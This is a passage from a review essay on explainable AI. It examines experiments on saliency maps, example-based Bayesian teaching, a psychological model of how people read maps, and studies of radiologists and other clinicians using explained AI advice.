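The last row is close to the fidelity that Yang and colleagues measured, as expected. Explanations raise fidelity by 11.44 points when the classifier is wrong and lower it by 6.36 points when it is right, so they raise overall fidelity only if the classifier is wrong in more than 6.36 / (6.36 + 11.44), or about 36%, of cases. With all 1,000 categories, this version of the network was wrong on 47% of photographs. At that error rate, explanations would raise fidelity by about two points. At a 10% error rate, they would lower it from about 80% to about 75%.

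An explanation that lowers overall fidelity can still be useful, because one kind of mistake may do much more harm than the other. In 100 cases with 10 errors, the explanation would help the user anticipate about one more error, but it would also lead her to wrongly expect an error in about six more of the correct cases. She would get five extra false alarms for each extra error she anticipates. A doctor might accept this if each false alarm only means a second look at an image, while someone sorting holiday photographs wouldn't.

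These rates may not hold in other settings. Participants had no feedback and didn't know how often the classifier was wrong. Someone who works with an accurate classifier every day would probably learn to trust it, and the maps might then do less damage on correct cases. The correct cases were also unusually hard, because the second label was always one of the two categories that the classifier most often confused with the right one. With ordinary alternatives, sensitivity would probably be higher in both groups.

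The task also differs from normal use. The teacher chose the helpful examples to support the classifier's answer and computed the map of the main photograph for that answer, so the explanation contained information about the answer participants had to guess. A user normally sees the label and has to decide whether to accept it, or she may have to predict the label for a new case before any explanation exists. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) suits this second situation better, because its participants learned to predict a simulated time-series classifier from heatmaps and then took the test without them.

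### Should an explanation concentrate on errors?

The results suggest that explanations can add the most when the classifier is wrong, since users without them already predict its correct answers fairly well. The selected examples failed in these cases, probably because the learner model assumes that users know how the network compares pictures. To teach the answer "flagpole" for a picture of a barn, the teacher looks for flagpoles that the network rates as similar to the picture and barns that it rates as dissimilar. But a user who knows what a barn looks like, and doesn't know how the network compares pictures, is unlikely to change her mind after seeing two unusual barns.

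It might work better for the teacher to show the classifier's label and choose examples that help the user judge whether it is right, instead of trying to convey which label the classifier gave. No direct replication of the 2021 experiment seems to exist, but *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this kind of approach. In that study, 98 English speakers checked a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The classifier was wrong in half of the 36 cases. With each case, participants saw three training images from the class the classifier had predicted.

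One group saw the nearest neighbours, the training images most similar to the new digit according to the network. The other saw images typical of the predicted class. To find them, Ford and Keane built an average image of each class, identified the regions that mattered most to the classifier, and picked the training images closest to the average in those regions.

This group was better at spotting errors. They rated the classifier's errors 2.49 on average on a five-point scale of how correct the answer seemed, compared with 2.83 for people who saw nearest neighbours. The two groups rated correct answers almost identically (4.33 and 4.35), so this group doesn't seem to have been more suspicious of the classifier in general. They also took about 13 seconds per case instead of 16.

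If the classifier mistakes a badly written 4 for another digit, the nearest neighbours are the most unusual examples of that other digit, which make the mistake look reasonable, whereas typical examples would make the mismatch obvious. Bayesian teaching probably has a similar problem when the target is the predicted label. The examples that best lead a user to infer "flagpole" also make "flagpole" seem plausible, so they would be a poor choice for someone deciding whether to believe the label.

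Ford and Keane had no group without examples, so we can't tell whether typical images helped or nearest neighbours did harm. Their participants also couldn't read Kannada, whereas most of Yang and colleagues' participants could recognise a barn. Users might learn nothing new from typical examples of familiar categories.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tested whether automatically selected example images helped people predict a system's decisions, in this case those of a program that drives a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw the images, and another group of 25 was told no explanation was available. The paper concludes that its method makes the program about as interpretable as manual selection does, but neither group saw manually selected images, so the comparison is indirect.

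Examples may also be the wrong way to explain a model's errors. A few photographs can show that a classifier confuses barns with flagpoles, but the user still has to work out when this happens. A description can state the condition directly, such as "the model often fails on linear equations". *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) tested such descriptions for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, decided whether they would use the model for each of a set of multiple-choice questions. They then read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and decided again for the same questions.

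Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting whether the model would fail. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The descriptions misled people on some subjects. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions to the wrong questions.

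Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which patterns of error to teach. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. A pattern such as "difficult problems" has high coverage but includes many questions that the model answers correctly, so a user who never relies on the model for them loses many correct answers. This is the base-rate problem applied to one group of cases at a time. When a pattern's error ratio is at least 0.5, the model is wrong in at least a third of the cases, which is close to the 36% at which explanations began to help in the image experiment.

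Such patterns become rarer as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five topics with an error ratio of at least 0.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors, so knowing that topic would not help a user anticipate the other 88.8%.

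## How people interpret a saliency map: a model tested on 89 images

The learner model in the 2021 experiment assumed that people compare pictures much as a neural network does. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), Yang and colleagues judged that this model's predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers. They also noted that the mathematics in the 2021 paper left out the paper's own claim that people think about an AI as they think about one another.

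The 2022 theory assumes that before a user sees a saliency map, she expects the classifier to choose the same label she would, which is known as belief projection. She also has some idea of which parts of the photograph she would mark to justify each label. When she sees the map, she compares it with the maps she would have made, and her expectation shifts towards the label whose map is most similar.

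Yang and colleagues decided against training a second neural network to predict people's answers from the maps, because nobody would know why such a network made its predictions or whether they would hold for new kinds of picture.

### From two similarities to one belief

In one trial of their experiment, the two possible labels were "toaster" and "quill". The theory calculates a user's belief in each label with Bayes' rule:

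P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, c is a label and e is the displayed map. The prior, P(c | x), is the user's belief that the classifier chose c before she sees the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is the probability that she would give this map herself as the reason for c. It depends on how similar the displayed map is to her own map for that label:

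p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

The likelihood is highest when the two maps match perfectly, and λ sets how quickly it falls as they diverge. This exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that the probability of people extending a property from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two seem less alike. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports his law with 605,019 human judgements, but these were about natural images, not explanations.

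For similarity, Yang and colleagues use a standard measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

The displayed map marks pixel i with strength eᵢ, and the user's own map marks it with strength dᵢ. The result is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern, even if one is fainter throughout, and 0 if they share no marked pixels.

Suppose a photograph has only four patches and the displayed map marks the first two. The user would mark only the first patch for "quill", so the similarity is 1 / (√2 × √1), or about 0.7. For "toaster" she would mark the other three, so the similarity is 1 / (√2 × √3), or about 0.4.

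Suppose also that her prior for "quill" is 0.4 and that λ is 5. The factor λ at the front of the likelihood cancels, which leaves exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, for "quill" and exp(−3), or about 0.05, for "toaster". Her new belief in "quill" is

0.4 × 0.22 / (0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.75

She leaned towards "toaster" before, but now clearly leans towards "quill". Participants in the real trial made the same switch to "quill", which was the classifier's answer.

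A shorter way to get this result is to multiply the odds on "quill" by exp[λ × (0.7 − 0.4)], or about 4.5. Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so similarities of 0.3 and 0 would change the odds by the same factor. A real user who saw such a poor match might decide that the map was faulty or that the classifier was doing something strange, but the theory doesn't allow for either conclusion.

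### Drawing maps and predicting the classifier

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues measured what people expect without a map, what maps they would draw, and what they conclude from the displayed map. They used different people for each measurement but the same 89 photographs. The classifier, again a ResNet-50, had labelled 30 of the photographs correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose between the true label and one false label.

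Forty-one people made their predictions without maps, and their average answer for each photograph served as the prior. Another 46 saw a saliency map with each photograph. In the drawing experiment, 65 people marked regions for the true label and 72 did so for the false one, and Yang and colleagues averaged the drawings for each label.

The drawing group given the true label had to enclose the object the label named, while the group given the false label had to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to. The first group's maps may therefore show the object's outline more than the reasons for the label. Yang and colleagues also discarded the work of many participants whose drawings were far from the group average, including 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label. Their planned rule would have discarded even more, so they relaxed it after collecting the data. The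 results were nearly the same under both rules.

People who saw no saliency maps chose the true label 73% of the time. The table shows average fidelity, calculated from the rounded coefficients that Yang and colleagues report.

| | Without maps | With maps | Theory's prediction with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Classifier right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% | 84% |

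As in 2021, maps helped people predict the classifier's errors but made their predictions slightly worse when the classifier was right. The theory reproduces both effects, although its equations don't include whether the classifier was right. The effect varied a lot from map to map, and fidelity fell on 33 of the 89 photographs.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual fidelity across the photographs was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the theory put them in exactly the right order. Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis. The correlation is impressive, but some of it must come from the prior, because people find some photographs easy with or without a map. The answers of the group without maps would therefore predict much of the order.

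### What the comparison of maps adds

Yang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the theory at a time and checked whether its predictions got worse. For each version with an adjustable λ, they fitted λ to 88 photographs, predicted the answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose a label.

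| Change to the theory | Increase in average squared error (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the map and keep the prior | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) |
| Add up the differences between maps pixel by pixel, instead of using cosine similarity | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) |
| Replace the exponential rule with a symmetrical beta distribution | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

All three changes made the predictions significantly worse. The effect of the first change can be estimated from how much the maps changed fidelity, which was 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17. Predictions that ignored the maps would therefore have an average squared error of about 0.035. The full theory reduces that by about 40%, so its typical error is about 15 percentage points instead of 19. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because each average comes from only about 40 people.

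The other two results are weaker evidence. The symmetrical beta distribution gives the same weight to a map that closely resembles the user's own as to one that looks nothing like it. Hardly anyone would expect people to reason that way, and almost any rule that rewards a closer match would probably have performed better. The pixel-by-pixel version is a more serious alternative, and it did worse by a much smaller margin (p = 0.02). Yang and colleagues also rescaled the maps differently for that version, so the choice of similarity measure may not explain the whole difference in performance.

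The paper doesn't test whether maps simply make people more sceptical. Participants chose the true label about 10 percentage points less often when they saw maps. A rule that lowered every prediction by that amount, whatever the map showed, would reduce the squared error by about 0.011, most of the full theory's reduction of 0.014. But when the classifier was right, this rule would predict fidelity of about 76%, while the theory predicts 84% and the actual figure was 83%. So the comparison of maps does seem to capture something that general scepticism doesn't, but the evidence for this is weaker than a correlation of 0.86 suggests.

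### Two labels that share a map

According to the theory, a map changes what a user believes only if it fits one label better than another. If a user would mark the dog's face for both "husky" and "Shih-tzu", every possible map is equally similar to the two maps she would draw, so none can change her mind. This happens because a saliency map can show where a classifier is attending but not what it does with the information there, as Müller (2024) points out in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*.

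A designer could use this to predict where maps will be useless. If people draw nearly the same map for two labels, the system needs another kind of explanation, such as a sentence about the shape of the ears. The user also has to know which alternative to consider. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish the questions "Why husky?", "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" and the broader "Why dog?". A map that marks the whole animal may be a good answer to "Why dog?" but no answer to "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?".

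The experiment supplied the alternative by printing two labels on the screen. Without them, a user looking at a toaster would probably never think of "quill". More labels also make a map less informative. Suppose the user would draw the same map for "quill" and "pen", and gives "toaster" a prior of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. With the similarities from the earlier example, the displayed map raises both "quill" and "pen" to about 0.37, so she still can't tell which one the classifier chose. The equation can handle any number of labels, but Yang and colleagues tested it with only two, and someone would have to draw a map for each additional label.

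The theory may also help explain a puzzling pattern in Müller's review of 68 user studies of saliency maps. Müller found that maps often had no effect on performance or made it worse. When people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer, maps usually helped only if the AI was wrong. When they had to judge the image, maps usually helped only if the AI was right. Both results make sense if maps tend to move people towards the AI's label. Someone predicting the AI's answer already expects the true label, so a map helps mainly when the AI chose a different one. Someone judging the image benefits only if the AI's label is true.

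### Persuasive maps and faithful maps

Under the theory, a saliency map persuades a user by resembling her own reasons. The equations don't depend on whether the map is *faithful*, meaning that it marks what drove the classifier's output.

Suppose a photograph shows a feather on a wooden desk, and the classifier labels it "quill" because of the desk. A map that marks the feather is unfaithful, but it will raise the user's belief in "quill". She will correctly predict the label, so the map will score well on a test of fidelity. She will also expect "quill" for a feather on a beach, and she may well be wrong. A faithful map that marks the desk might leave her puzzled about this photograph but better prepared for the next one. A test with new photographs and no maps would be more likely to detect this difference between the two maps.

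*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean an explanation's power to convince, whether or not the explanation is faithful or the model is correct, and argues that designers who pursue it face an ethical issue. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that the issue arises in practice. They trained a small neural network to predict how people respond to an AI's recommendation and to scores for each feature. Starting from random scores, they adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They did not use the AI model itself to set the scores, and required only that the scores add up in favour of its recommendation.

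The altered scores significantly improved people's decisions in most of the four tasks when the targets were benign. With hostile targets, such as getting people to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't, the scores made decisions less fair. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations. These explanations contained almost no information about the model, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation has taught anyone about it.

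Experts may be especially open to this kind of persuasion because they have firm reasons of their own to compare an explanation with. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation consisted of a saliency map and a score for the map's faithfulness. The maps marked either the regions an expert would look at or irrelevant ones, and the scores were either very high or very low.

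Experts' trust followed how well the map matched their own knowledge, while laypeople's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, though some of the results for laypeople were not statistically significant. Students acted as experts on the sex of monarch butterflies after a short lesson and as laypeople on chest X-rays, where doctors were the experts. The samples were small and the classifiers were imaginary. Real systems rarely show a faithfulness score next to the map, so laypeople would usually have less information than they did here.

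Faithfulness is not enough either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people predicted how a simulated classifier would label jagged curves. A heatmap stayed on the screen during the test to show which part of the curve determined the label. The experimenters shifted the marked region so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part.

| Overlap with the right part | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
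|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Heatmaps with an overlap of 70% or 55% barely helped participants beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. At 85% overlap they did better than guessing, and the difference in accuracy between 85% and 100% overlap could have been due to chance. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed close to 50% accuracy while others did very well, and most couldn't identify the pattern the classifier detected, which was a peak or a dip in the marked region. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

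A system that selects maps should therefore check the two properties separately. In Bayesian teaching, a designer could do this through the prior weight on each explanation, giving unfaithful maps a weight of zero and using the learner model to choose among the rest. If the classifier's reasons are unlike anything a person would think of, the remaining maps may all fail to convey the label. It would then be better to explain those reasons in words than to show a more familiar map.

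### Averages and individual users

The theory predicts the average answer for a photograph, which can conceal large differences between people. Suppose users' average prior for "quill" is 0.5. If every user's prior is 0.5, the map from the earlier example raises the average belief to about 0.82. If half the users are 99% sure of "quill" and the other half are 99% sure of "toaster", the same map raises the average only to about 0.52, because neither half moves much. Yang and colleagues' model can't distinguish these cases. The drawing experiment also removed people whose maps were unusual. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have had different ideas about what matters in a picture, and a real system's explanations would have to work for them too.

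Later work by Rawshan and colleagues models each user separately. After their think-aloud study, they asked 335 people online to predict classifiers from tables of five attributes. For each session, they found the strategy that best matched the person's answers and estimated settings such as how quickly the person forgot earlier cases. Among people who saw only the importance of each attribute, 37% to 39% seemed to add up the scores, while 22% to 35% seemed to ignore them. When the scores also showed which label each attribute favoured, everyone seemed to add them up except those whose answers were best described as random guessing. So the format of an explanation can make users more alike, which would make a single learner model more realistic.

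The model assigned higher probabilities to people's actual answers than three standard machine-learning methods did. But on a measure that penalises extra parameters, a plain neural network did better for scores that showed a direction (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

### Other explanations, and better ones

Yang and colleagues suggest extending their theory to text and tables by using what psychologists know about similarity in those domains. As of 2026, nobody seems to have done this. Rawshan and colleagues cite the theory as a model of what people expect from saliency maps, but they base their own model on research into how people remember and reuse past cases. To handle saliency maps, their model would need an extra component to turn images into a list of recognisable features.

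In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the same three researchers, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, also compared explanations that state rules with ones that give each attribute a weight. They tested 340 people and modelled a user who picks whichever way of reasoning offers the best trade-off between accuracy and time. Weights worked better for judging wine, where the attributes had roughly additive effects, and rules worked better for mushrooms, where the effects weren't additive. People found rules harder to remember than to read. The 2022 theory does not include memory, because its users always have the map in front of them.

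*See What I Mean?* covers more kinds of explanation but makes no numerical predictions. It treats understandability as a property of the explanation itself, which depends on whether people can see it clearly, read it and interpret it. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 theory, where the same map can convince one user but not another because they started with different expectations.

Using such models to produce better explanations is mostly still a proposal. Rawshan and colleagues suggest training explanation methods on the decisions of simulated users, and cite Li and Yin's work as a way to do it. They warn that optimising only for correct predictions may neglect other goals, such as trust, and that firm conclusions require studies with real users.

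More modestly, Yang and colleagues propose using their theory to pick out promising maps for researchers to test on people. They didn't do this in 2022, when the displayed maps still came from a teacher that used the classifier as its learner model. The main obstacle is that the theory needs people's own drawings for every photograph and every label. To cover 89 photographs with two labels each, Yang and colleagues recruited 240 people and kept the drawings of 137. They hope software will one day be able to approximate such drawings.

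## Radiologists and a pneumothorax detector: predicting a model and making a good decision

The people who guessed whether a classifier had labelled an image "toaster" or "quill" had nothing to decide afterwards, but a doctor who uses an image classifier has to treat a patient. The Rutgers group tested its method with doctors in *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), using a system that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays.

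The eight participants were a medical student, a radiology resident in New York and six residents in London. The residents had worked as radiologists for three years on average. Each participant saw explanations that combined example X-rays with saliency maps. They first predicted the detector's diagnoses, then said whether they would certify the detector for similar images.

### Four numbers and four X-rays

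The detector works in two stages. A neural network called AlbuNet gives every pixel a probability of showing pneumothorax, and a much simpler rule turns these probabilities into one diagnosis for the whole image. Folke and colleagues rewrote the rule so that a learner model could use it:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w₁x₁ − b₁)]) × 1 / (1 + exp[−(w₂x₂ − b₂)])

Here x₁ is a pixel's probability, and x₂ reflects how many suspicious pixels the image contains and where this one ranks among them. Each factor is a soft threshold that rises from 0 to 1, and w and b set its steepness and position. The image's score is the highest p among its pixels. A pixel in a large bright patch might get 0.98 on the first factor and 0.95 on the second, which gives 0.93. A lone bright pixel might get 0.98 and 0.02, which gives 0.02. The new rule was right on 90% of images, compared with 86% for the original.

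The learner model has the same two stages and takes AlbuNet's probabilities as given. It estimates the detector's four numbers from four X-rays, whereas the detector gets them from the whole training set. Folke and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of four X-rays, each with one correct diagnosis of pneumothorax, one correct all-clear, one false alarm and one missed case. For each new X-ray, the teacher kept the sets that led the learner model to give the detector's diagnosis a probability within one millionth of 1, and picked one of those sets at random.

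No person would be that sure after four X-rays. The extreme confidence probably comes from the fitting. If the two thresholds can separate the four examples perfectly, the best-fitting curves are as steep as possible, and nearly every new image scores close to 0 or 1. Passing the limit is therefore weak evidence that a set would teach a person well. The study also included no deliberately poor sets, so the learner model's scores couldn't be checked against people's answers the way they were in the photograph experiment.

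The learner model learns from the detector's diagnoses of the four X-rays, whether or not they are correct. The participants knew that two of the four were errors, but the model doesn't use this information. The designers used the prior weight on sets to require one example of each kind. This requirement may be the most useful feature of the explanation for a doctor, because half the examples show how the detector fails.

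### Six correct predictions out of eight

In the prediction task, the detector was right on four of the eight X-rays. Participants first gave their own diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 100. They then viewed the four examples one at a time, each with its saliency map, the true diagnosis, the detector's diagnosis and the probability behind it. Finally, they saw the saliency map for the new X-ray, predicted the detector's diagnosis, and learned whether they were right.

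The radiologists predicted six of the eight diagnoses correctly on average, and everyone got between five and seven. Someone who guessed would get four on average, and someone who diagnosed every case perfectly and assumed the detector always agreed would also get four. The detector's actual diagnosis still helped to explain the predictions after Folke and colleagues accounted for the radiologists' own diagnoses, so belief projection can't fully explain them.

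But nobody made these predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. The saliency map also came close to showing the model's diagnosis. Unlike most such maps, it displayed AlbuNet's probabilities, from which the second stage calculates that diagnosis. Someone who saw a large bright patch could predict "pneumothorax" without looking at the examples. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that experiments of this kind hide the classifier's answer because participants could otherwise read it off instead of inferring it.

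Folke and colleagues' analysis shows that participants' own diagnoses influenced their predictions when the detector reported a pneumothorax, but not when it reported none. This doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that participants relied on their own diagnoses when the detector was right but not when it was wrong, because half of the detector's diagnoses of each kind were errors.

### Certifying a detector by agreeing with it

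The certification task used 16 more X-rays, and this time participants saw the detector's diagnosis. For half of the X-rays, they were also given examples and saliency maps, and for the other half, only the new X-ray's saliency map. Folke and colleagues paired similar X-rays and put one from each pair in each half to make the comparison fairer.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 46 | 18 |
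| Detector wrong | 25 | 39 |

Participants certified the detector in 72% of the cases it got right and 39% of those it got wrong. The examples made no reliable difference, although a study with eight participants could easily miss a modest benefit. Every case came with a saliency map, so the experiment can't show whether the maps helped.

Agreement with the detector's diagnosis explains most of these decisions. Folke and colleagues asked six of the participants whether they agreed with each diagnosis. These six certified the detector three times when they disagreed with it, and apparently refused five times when they agreed. Across the whole group, participants cited agreement as a reason for 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. A doctor who reads X-rays reasonably well and certifies whatever she agrees with will certify correct diagnoses more often than wrong ones, even without an explanation.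 To show that the explanations produced appropriate trust, the study would have needed, for comparison, doctors who saw only the diagnosis.

The exceptions are more encouraging. Some participants wrote that the detector was right overall but had misjudged another part of the lung. Others refused to certify a correct diagnosis because the detector had done badly on similar cases, such as lungs with earlier surgery. They had learned something about when the detector fails, which goes beyond the target inference, its label for one X-ray. In the table, such a refusal counts as a mistake because decisions about similar images are scored by whether the detector was right on a single image.

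### Five aims and one score

The US defence research agency DARPA, which helped fund the study, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the programme's aims were to develop more explainable models that stay accurate and to find ways to convey explanations to users.

The pneumothorax study gave uneven attention to the five aims that Yang and Shafto set for an explanation.

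| Aim: the user can | What the study measured |
|---|---|
| Predict the model | Predictions for eight X-rays |
| Understand why it gives an output | Written comments, without a score |
| Know when it will fail | Certification of right and wrong diagnoses, mixed with the doctor's own diagnostic skill |
| Trust it | The same certifications, with no patient affected |
| Correct it | Nothing |

### What people ask about an AI

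A designer could also start from users' questions. *Questioning the AI* (2020) drew on interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users wanted to know, and it lists nine kinds of question. Users ask what data the system learned from, what its output means, how well it performs and how it works overall. About a single case, they ask why the system gave this output, why it didn't give another, and what would happen if some detail changed. They also ask how to get a different result and how to keep the one they have.

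A test of prediction best fits the question about changed details. The four X-rays also give some idea of performance, since the model got two of them wrong. Neither the test nor the X-rays address "why not?" or "how do I get a different result?"

The designers were reporting their users' needs second-hand, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found no earlier study that had tested the list directly with end users. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) reports what nine doctors and research nurses said they would ask a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. The paper classifies one set of five questions, of which one was about the output and four asked why. People with more experience of AI asked more questions, and more varied ones, so a list of what novices ask may leave out things novices would want to know.

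In a review of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller argues that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. They are contrastive because "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected. They are selected because people want a few relevant causes, not all of them. They are social because people fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes. Miller adds that causes explain better than probabilities, and that a statistical pattern rarely satisfies people unless they also learn what causes it.

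Bayesian teaching fits the social part of this account well, since the learner model is a set of beliefs about the other person's beliefs. It can also represent a contrast, because Bayes' rule compares the target with alternatives, but someone has to choose the right alternative. For example, to explain why a bird isn't a magpie, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) recommends pointing to the white colouring and larger wingspan that a magpie would have, rather than features the two birds share.

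Users often expect the AI to give the answer they would give themselves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that an explanation should contrast the AI's answer with the one the person would probably have given. Many technical methods instead use the nearest alternative inside the model. A learner model that includes belief projection could supply the contrast the paper recommends, because it starts with the label the user would choose.

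Selection is harder to fit into the framework. Miller uses the term for choosing which causes to mention, but the teacher selects examples for a given target. Choosing the causes corresponds to choosing the target, which the designer does before the calculation starts.

### Why prediction may not help a decision

To make a good decision, the doctor needs to know when to overrule the AI. Being able to guess its answer doesn't help her, because she usually sees it anyway.

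Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of X-rays, a detector is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 72% of X-rays, and they disagree on 26%. When they disagree, the detector is right 69% of the time, so an explanation helps her beat the detector only if it lets her settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. If she settles 75% of them correctly, her overall accuracy is 91.5%. Participants who certified only what they agreed with were, in effect, keeping to their own view, which would make the radiologist in this example right 80% of the time.

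In two online experiments and a think-aloud study, Buçinca et al. (2020, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*) found that results on tasks such as predicting an AI's decisions did not reliably indicate how well people made actual decisions with its help. Ratings of trust and preference didn't either.

People's ability to predict a model and the decisions they make with it can improve together. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study from the DARPA programme in which people played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper. After receiving explanations, they understood the helper better and the team played better. Knowing what the helper would do was useful because players could choose tactics that used its strengths and avoided its weaknesses. That knowledge is less useful to a radiologist reading a diagnosis that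 is already on the screen.

Studies of saliency maps show a similar divide. In Müller's review, the maps helped less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. They helped most consistently when people looked for bugs or biases in a classifier, which is closer to an engineer's work than a doctor's.

### Doctors who see an explanation

Two reviews from 2026 cover the clinical evidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these studies tested how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim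 for appropriate trust (accepting advice only when it deserves acceptance) rather than more trust.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, give a more favourable count, classifying 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions as positive. But their positive examples include a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and 88.5% with the prediction and saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The count therefore partly measures the value of AI advice, and I would give more weight to Jackson and colleagues' figures on whether explanations add anything.

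Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies. In the only one they describe as a real-time deployment, 45 emergency doctors saw an AI's reading of chest X-rays, with heatmaps, during their normal work and didn't change their diagnoses. Another study gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer images, and their accuracy fell. Only six of the studies directly tested whether explanations protect against wrong advice, and of those, two found that they did and two found that they made matters worse.

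Examples did better than heatmaps, which is encouraging for Bayesian teaching, but the evidence is limited. The largest of these studies randomly assigned 118 non-experts to different explanations. Images altered so that the AI's answer would change beat two kinds of saliency map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a study of 16 clinicians, similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that examples help because doctors have to compare cases actively. The pneumothorax study offered such a comparison and found no reliable benefit, but it had fewer than ten clinicians, which the review treats as a high risk of bias.

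Even within dermatology, studies differ on whether explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with plain AI advice and with explained advice. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with plain advice and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed another data set from expert dermatologists and found no gain from explanations, but combining the human's and the AI's independent judgements raised accuracy by three percentage points. Where a hospital can collect both judgements independently, it may gain more by combining them than by explaining the AI's advice to the doctor.

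The largest recent experiment with radiologists used written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The advice was a diagnosis without explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without explanation.

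The format also changed the advice itself, which was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step arguments and 75% with bare diagnoses, so better advice could account for much of the gain. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for correctness, but disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. However, that restriction left fewer cases and removed those where the advice mattered most.

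The list of diagnoses did surprisingly badly. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when a bare diagnosis was wrong. These percentages come from a handful of cases, but naming alternatives doesn't seem to be enough to make an explanation contrastive in Miller's sense, which requires showing why one answer fits and another doesn't.

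*Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes an earlier study of AI recommendations for treating sepsis, in which clinicians who thought aloud found comparisons of alternative treatments particularly persuasive. But this doesn't show that comparisons improve clinicians' decisions, which would have to be tested.

### Changing the target to suit the user

Yang, Folke and Shafto can reply that none of this counts against their framework, because the target inference should depend on what the explanation is used for. They accept that some studies pair a target with the wrong task. For instance, teaching a user the label that one model gives to one image helps little when the user has to choose the better of two models. For that task, they suggest making the target the difference between the two models' predictions.

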